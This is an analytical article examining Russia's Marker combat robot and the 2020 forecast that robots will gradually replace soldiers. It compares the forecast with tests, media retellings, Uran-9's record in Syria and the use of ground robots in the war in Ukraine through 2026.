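iHLS's *Russia Preparing for Robot Battles* reported Bendett's expectation that Russia would test groups of five platforms in the spring of 2020. They would include Marker and the Kungas robots, a family of different sizes that one operator can control from a single console. Marker would probably run in fully autonomous mode, with a human watching and perhaps correcting its choice of targets. By late April, Atherton was writing that the swarm tests would come later in the year. The National Interest went further and described a group of five robots whose single operator would only have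 to switch them on and refuel them. That was the magazine's description, not a quotation from Davydov, and it leaves out the human monitor of the planned test.

It is unclear whether the 2020 test took place. In June 2020, Martyanov still listed group control among the problems on which FPI would report after the final tests in 2021. In 2021, Vishnyakov said his colleagues had developed a module to control the movement of several platforms. During the acceptance tests that December, four platforms moved along a designated route in the Chelyabinsk region and reached their destination.

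When Dudorov announced the end of the project in January 2022, he called "autonomous group interaction" its most important result, Popular Science reported. The December drive only weakly supports this, because four vehicles could complete a set route by each following the one in front, or by each driving it separately and keeping their distance. Either method would be useful for a supply convoy, but neither requires the vehicles to divide a task. The acceptance tests may have included harder exercises that the developers did not publicise.

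Dudorov's boldest figure, from April 2023, was a swarm of up to 100 drones. www1.ru (2023) reported that Marker "will be able" to launch swarms of that size, but Dudorov's own sentence began with "Potentially" and referred to containers that the company could install. Each BAS-80 weighs about 2.5 kg, so a hundred would weigh about 250 kg without their containers, a twelfth of the vehicle's weight. Carrying them looks feasible, but controlling them would be much harder. The drones would have to avoid one another and share out targets, and their range of up to 30 km would take them well beyond the distance at which an operator could control Marker in 2020.

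| Claim | Speaker and date | Public demonstration | What remains unshown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project complete in 2021 | Davydov, April 2020 | Acceptance tests in December 2021; work completed in January 2022 | Detailed test results |
| Demonstrator of five platforms | Davydov, 2020 | Five built; four drove a route together | All five sharing one task |
| Modules for guns, grenade launchers, drones and loitering munitions | Davydov, 2020 | Firing trials and a reconnaissance-drone launcher in 2019 | A strike by an armed drone launched from Marker |
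| Autonomous 30 km drive | FPI, 30 December 2020 | FPI's account of one run over snowy forest-steppe | Number of interventions; driving under jamming or fire |
| Fully autonomous patrol | FPI, 21 October 2021 | Ten-day trial of one vehicle at Vostochny | Telling staff from intruders |
| Autonomous group interaction | Dudorov, January 2022 | Four vehicles on a designated route, December 2021 | Dividing a task; coping with the loss of a vehicle |
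| Potentially up to 100 drones per vehicle | Dudorov, April 2023 | None known | Launch and control of such a swarm |

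## The forecast that robots will replace soldiers

On 21 April 2020 Davydov told the state news agency RIA Novosti that "living fighters will gradually begin to be replaced by their robotic 'brothers'". He said these robots could act "faster, more accurately and more selectively than people". Atherton reported the forecast in English in Forbes on 30 April, and later retellings cite that article.

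Davydov probably made the forecast in the same interview as his remarks on Marker's schedule. Global Times dates his account of Marker's drones to the same Tuesday, and dfnc.ru credits the remarks on the schedule to RIA Novosti, though he could have spoken to the agency twice. If it was a single interview, he made the forecast while explaining why his foundation was paying for an experimental vehicle, rather than announcing an army plan.

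Davydov said soldiers would "gradually begin" to give way to robots, but he gave no date or number. He was less cautious about how well the robots perform, saying in the English translation that they "can" already outperform people, although Marker's joint firing trials with Defence Ministry units were still months away.

Davydov is not known to have said who would decide to open fire. *Russia Says It's on the Brink of Robot Warfare* (2020), an article that a blog reposted on 14 May, adds after his claims that no algorithm yet allowed a machine to make that decision alone. That comment seems to come from the article rather than from Davydov.

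### How "gradually" became "soon"

Atherton's headline attributed the forecast to "Russia", although Davydov was deputy head of a research foundation that could not order weapons for the army. Atherton wrote that for Russia the change was a matter of "when, not if". But he presented the remark as part of a wider Russian effort to "augment" the armed forces with autonomous machines, a more modest aim than replacing soldiers.

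Al Bawaba's *Will Russia Replace Human Soldiers With Robots?* (2020) repeated several of the Forbes article's cautions, including that some Russian robots had underperformed in earlier combat tests and that the technology to let a machine lawfully decide to kill was not ready. But its opening presented the forecast as a goal, describing Russia as "reportedly aiming to replace human soldiers".

The reposted article of 14 May went much further, describing an army of "Terminator-like robot soldiers" that could "soon" replace humans. It attributed this to a new report from Russia's military research centre, but the source was an interview with Davydov, not a report. The article's next paragraph still included his word "gradually".

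In *Will Russia deploy squads of robotic soldiers on the battlefield by 2025?*, written for the entertainment channel Syfy, Spry described the robots as "stronger" as well as faster, and "infinitely more accurate" than any trained marksman. He also called the weapons "self-aware". Davydov had mentioned neither strength nor awareness. But Spry expected the reality to be milder than a Terminator film, and he wrote that robots would "partially" replace infantry, which is closer to what Davydov said.

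The year 2025 in Spry's headline came from an unnamed source in the defence industry, not from Davydov. Sputnik's *Russia to Create Contingent of Combat Robots by 2025* (2019) quoted this source five months before Davydov spoke. The source said that a contingent of five robots based on Marker might exist by 2025, when development should be finished, and that the robots would join the armed forces afterwards.

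Two days later, DefenseMirror's *Russian Military to get Combat Robots by 2025* (2019) stated the date more firmly, quoting a source, through RIA Novosti, as saying that Marker "will enter service" by 2025. Both articles describe five robots with one person to look after them, so the source was probably the same. In April 2020 The National Interest printed the service date beside Davydov's remarks on Marker. Spry then applied 2025 to Davydov's forecast that robots would replace soldiers, although it had originally been a tentative date for one group of five robots.

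### Grigoriev's forecast of 2016

Davydov's superior, Grigoriev, had made a similar prediction four years earlier. On 6 July 2016 the Russian broadcaster RT published *War machine* (2016), which predicted in its headline that robots would replace soldiers. Lifeboat Foundation's *Era of conventional wars over* quotes Grigoriev as telling RT that "future warfare will involve operators and machines, not soldiers shooting at each other".

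In Grigoriev's version, people still take part in the war but stay away from the shooting. FPI had described a similar role for people almost from the start. In August 2013, a representative of the foundation described a project to move the human as far as possible from the line of fire while "giving him control of the robotic devices fighting for him", according to The Moscow Times' *Kurchatov Institute Developing Robot Soldiers* (2013).

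Davydov's published sentence doesn't mention an operator, though he may have mentioned one elsewhere in the interview or assumed one. The difference matters because Grigoriev's forecast could come true with teleoperation alone. A forecast that robots will act more selectively than people is harder to fulfil that way, since a person would still do the selecting.

FPI's description of Marker in 2020 was also more modest. CNA reports that the foundation and Android Technics called it a "soldier's assistant on the battlefield". That June, Martyanov, the head of FPI's robotics centre, gave TASS an interview that ran under a headline about an army of clever Markers instead of an army of terminators. Davydov's colleagues were building an assistant, but such a machine could later become a replacement for soldiers, so he was not contradicting them.

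### Faster, more accurate, more selective

These are three separate claims, and a robot could satisfy one while failing another.

To compare speed, testers would time a robot and a soldier from the moment a target appears to the first hit. Timing only the turret would leave out the time spent recognising the target. If an operator has to approve the shot, their reaction time and the radio link's delay also count. Much of a robot's speed may therefore come from removing human checks.

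A test of accuracy would compare the share of shots that hit when robots and soldiers fire the same weapon at still and moving targets from stated distances. Testers would also need a human gunner to control the robot's turret remotely, so they could separate what the software adds from the advantage of a steady mount.

Dudorov made the closest thing to a public comparison in August 2023, more than three years after Davydov's forecast. He said that Marker, fitted with a rifle and grenade-launcher module, had hit targets "much faster and more accurately than a shooter" during a motorised rifle exercise with automatic target recognition. www1.ru's *Russian robot "Marker" taught to shoot faster and more accurately* (2023) reports his explanation that the module has fast, gearless drives and that the sight moves separately from the weapons. So the sight can look for the next target while a weapon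 is still pointing at the last one.

The mechanism is plausible, but the result can't be assessed because Dudorov gave no times, hit rates, distances or number of targets, and did not say what weapon the human shooter had. He was also speaking for the manufacturer. The same article reports that engineers were still working on the accuracy and selectivity of the shooting. Dudorov said an operator was involved only in deciding to perform a task, so the software apparently did the rest in the exercise. However, every target on a range is meant to be shot at, so the exercise did not test whether the software could recognize what it should not shoot.

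Selectivity means choosing the right people to shoot at, and good marksmanship does not help with that. Suppose a robot's camera picks out 100 people in a village, five of them fighters, and its software classifies fighters and civilians correctly 95% of the time. On average, it will mark 4.75 of the five fighters and 4.75 of the 95 civilians as targets, so half of its targets will be civilians.

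More generally, let *p* be the share of fighters among the people in view, *s* the chance that the software recognises a fighter and *f* the chance that it mistakes a civilian for one. The share of civilians among its targets is

(1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *ps*].

To bring this share down to 5% in the same village, the software could mistake only about one civilian in 380. A more accurate gun would not change the share at all. It would hit more of the fighters and more of the civilians. (The numbers are an illustration, not measurements of Marker.)

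Appearance is also not enough to settle who may be attacked. A soldier who surrenders still wears his uniform, and a farmer may carry a rifle. A proper test would include such cases and put soldiers through the same scenes, because people also make terrible mistakes, especially when frightened. Davydov could reasonably argue that a robot can wait, since it does not have to shoot first to save its own life. There is no public test of whether Marker holds its fire in such cases.

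Bendett, the CNA analyst, told Forbes that the Defence Ministry justified robots by the soldiers' lives they would save. He added that this assumed an unmanned system could "eventually" tell military targets from civilian ones. But a robot can save soldiers' lives without being better than a soldier at anything. Even a slow machine that shoots badly may be worth sending instead of a person.

### Uran-9 in Syria

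Before Davydov spoke, Russia had tried an armed ground robot, the Uran-9, in the war in Syria in 2018. The Uran-9 is a combat vehicle with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles. DefenseMirror reported in November 2019 that Vladimir Dmitriev, head of the arms maker Kalashnikov, had acknowledged problems with its control, mobility, and reconnaissance and surveillance. He said engineers had corrected them.

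These faults matter for Davydov's comparison because an operator who has trouble controlling a vehicle can't react quickly with it, and a vehicle that observes its surroundings poorly doesn't give anyone a good basis for choosing targets. Writing for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, Bendett recounts that the trial led to a very public Russian admission that the technology was not ready for direct combat and was suited to stationary or guard duty under an operator's direct supervision.

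The Defence Ministry still bought a number of Uran-9s in 2021, after changes to the design, and the robot then appeared in public once, at the Zapad-2021 exercise. Writing in early 2023, Bendett found no sign of it in the fighting in Ukraine. Because the Syrian trial is old, it is weaker evidence of what software can recognise today than of how much can go wrong when a robot is used outside the test range.

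### Four Markers in Donbas

By January 2023, Rogozin had left Roscosmos and was leading a group of military advisers called the Tsar Wolves. On 26 January, he said that Marker would go to Ukraine to fight tanks. Popular Science's *Russia’s robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool* noted that a conceptual project was now "being touted as a wonder weapon". *Russia Says It Will Fast-Track Testing of Tank-Killing Robot in Ukraine* (Hauptman, 2023) reported that Rogozin was sending four of the five Markers.

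Rogozin announced their arrival on 2 February. His film showed two vehicles coming off trucks, while Army Recognition's *Russian Marker combat anti-tank robots UGVs arrive in Ukraine* (2023), citing TASS, gives the number as four. Both can be true, but the figure of four comes from Rogozin. He said specialists had begun testing algorithms for fighting as a group and promised to load images of targets and install anti-tank weapons.

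It was unclear how much the robots would do on their own. Bendett thought they might run by remote control, drive themselves while an operator chose the targets, or even choose targets while the operator made the final decision.

Bendett thought reconnaissance was the most sensible use for Marker. Parked behind a wall, it could raise a drone on a power cable to 150 metres, which Rogozin claimed would give a view of 15 to 20 km. Attacking tanks would be far riskier, because Ukrainian drones watched the front constantly and Marker had never been in combat. Soldiers might also have to recover a damaged Marker under fire, which would defeat the purpose of sending a robot.

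There is no known public account of a Marker fighting in Donbas. Bendett saw indications that Rogozin planned a first test well behind the lines. In late March 2023 Rogozin told TASS that the version with Kornet missiles would go into serial production immediately after tests at a Russian proving ground, so the promised anti-tank robot had not yet finished testing. Almost two years later www1.ru (2025) reported that Russia was preparing for serial production, citing a military expert who relied on an unnamed source. The developers had meanwhile taken account of "a number of comments". If Marker fought in 2023, nobody has published results that would help judge Davydov's forecast.

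### Supply, evacuation and assault in Ukraine

Simpler ground robots spread much faster. The Russian defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said that industry and volunteer organisations had delivered several hundred to the army in 2024, and that it would receive significantly more in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025). In May 2026, The Telegraph published *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line ‘cavalry’*. The two figures cover different years and probably different kinds of machine, so their ratio would not be meaningful, but both suggest use on a far larger scale than five experimental vehicles.

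A supply robot has to carry ammunition or food to a position, and an evacuation robot has to bring back a wounded person without making the injuries worse. Neither has to identify an enemy, and an operator can steer both by camera. Online.UA's *Robots won't replace people completely in Russia's war against Ukraine* reports that Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands a company in Ukraine's Da Vinci Wolves battalion, considers robots effective for this work but does not expect them to replace people soon.

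An officer of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade is more ambitious. Online.UA's *Ukrainian military working to replace infantry with robots as much as possible* gives preserving soldiers' lives as the reason, and its examples are again evacuation and supply. The two officers disagree less than the headlines suggest, because a robot that takes ammunition forward replaces a soldier on a dangerous road, even if soldiers in the trench still fire the ammunition.

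Fighting robots would come closer to what Davydov described. dev.ua's *The General Staff of the Armed Forces of Ukraine plans to create* describes a concept for strongpoints where combat modules would replace infantry at the front. People would control the modules remotely, which matches Grigoriev's war of operators and machines. Holding a fixed position is easier for a robot than an assault, which requires crossing broken ground under fire and identifying who is inside a building.

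Russia is also preparing robots for assaults. Kretsul (2026) reported in the newspaper Izvestia, in *Беспилотная серия*, that the Defence Ministry showed new machines called Nerekhta and Karakal for reconnaissance and assault in July 2026. Troops had helped improve some of the new designs using experience from the front. During the Tsentr-2026 exercise that autumn, airborne troops landed two other types, Omich-2 and Kurier, which are meant to support assault groups. Vesti's *Путину доложили об опыте использования роботов российскими военными* (2026) reports that the commander of the Ground Forces told Putin the army had developed tactics for its robots. In the support role, the robots accompany assault troops, and an exercise does not show how well they would perform against an enemy.

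In May 2026 Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told The Telegraph that a fight between ground robots was "a matter of time". By 7 October the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty had reported, in *В зоне СВО состоялась первая битва роботов, победа за РФ* (2026), that the first such battle had taken place and that Russia had won. This Russian claim of victory needs confirmation from a source outside Russia. Even if the battle took place as announced, two people could have fought it by remote control.

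### What would count as replacement

Analysts contrast Russia's plans for military robots with its limited means. Marcinek and Han (2023) studied military robotisation for the US research organisation RAND in *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*. They note that some Russian strategists favoured an asymmetric response over matching adversaries' capabilities. Replacing soldiers with robots could be part of such a response. But Marcinek and Han thought that sanctions, export controls and tighter finances would probably force Russia to abandon some of its modernisation programmes. Zysk draws a similar contrast in the title of her 2023 study of Russian defence AI, *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*.

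Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, distinguishes automation from autonomy. An army could replace many soldiers at the front with remotely controlled or automated machines while people still made every decision to fire. This would fulfill the first half of Davydov's sentence without showing that robots are more selective than people.

The best defence of Davydov's 2020 forecast is that he said "gradually". Six years later, the Russian and Ukrainian armies both use ground robots in large numbers, and Ukraine's General Staff is considering positions without infantry. Anyone who dismissed the forecast in 2020 because Uran-9 had failed would have misjudged the direction of events. But his wording also makes the forecast easy to defend, because replacement would "begin" once a single robot did one soldier's job. Remotely controlled mine-clearing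 vehicles, which Russia has used in Donbas, already do that.

A stricter test would count how many people an army needs for each robot. The unnamed source from 2019 complained that one robot used to need five people to keep it running, and promised one person for five robots. At the old ratio, robots keep soldiers out of the line of fire but increase the number of people an army needs. The promised ratio could reduce that number if it counts operators and recovery crews as well as maintenance staff.

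Cost also affects whether armies replace soldiers with robots. In *Эксперт рассказал, смогут ли человекоподобные роботы заменить пехотинцев*, published by the Moscow broadcaster Moskva 24 on 24 November 2026, an expert named Lobaev forecast that humanoid robots may soon replace infantrymen. According to the article, combat robots could become two to three times cheaper within two years. If they do, armies may buy them in large numbers well before anyone has shown that they shoot better than people.
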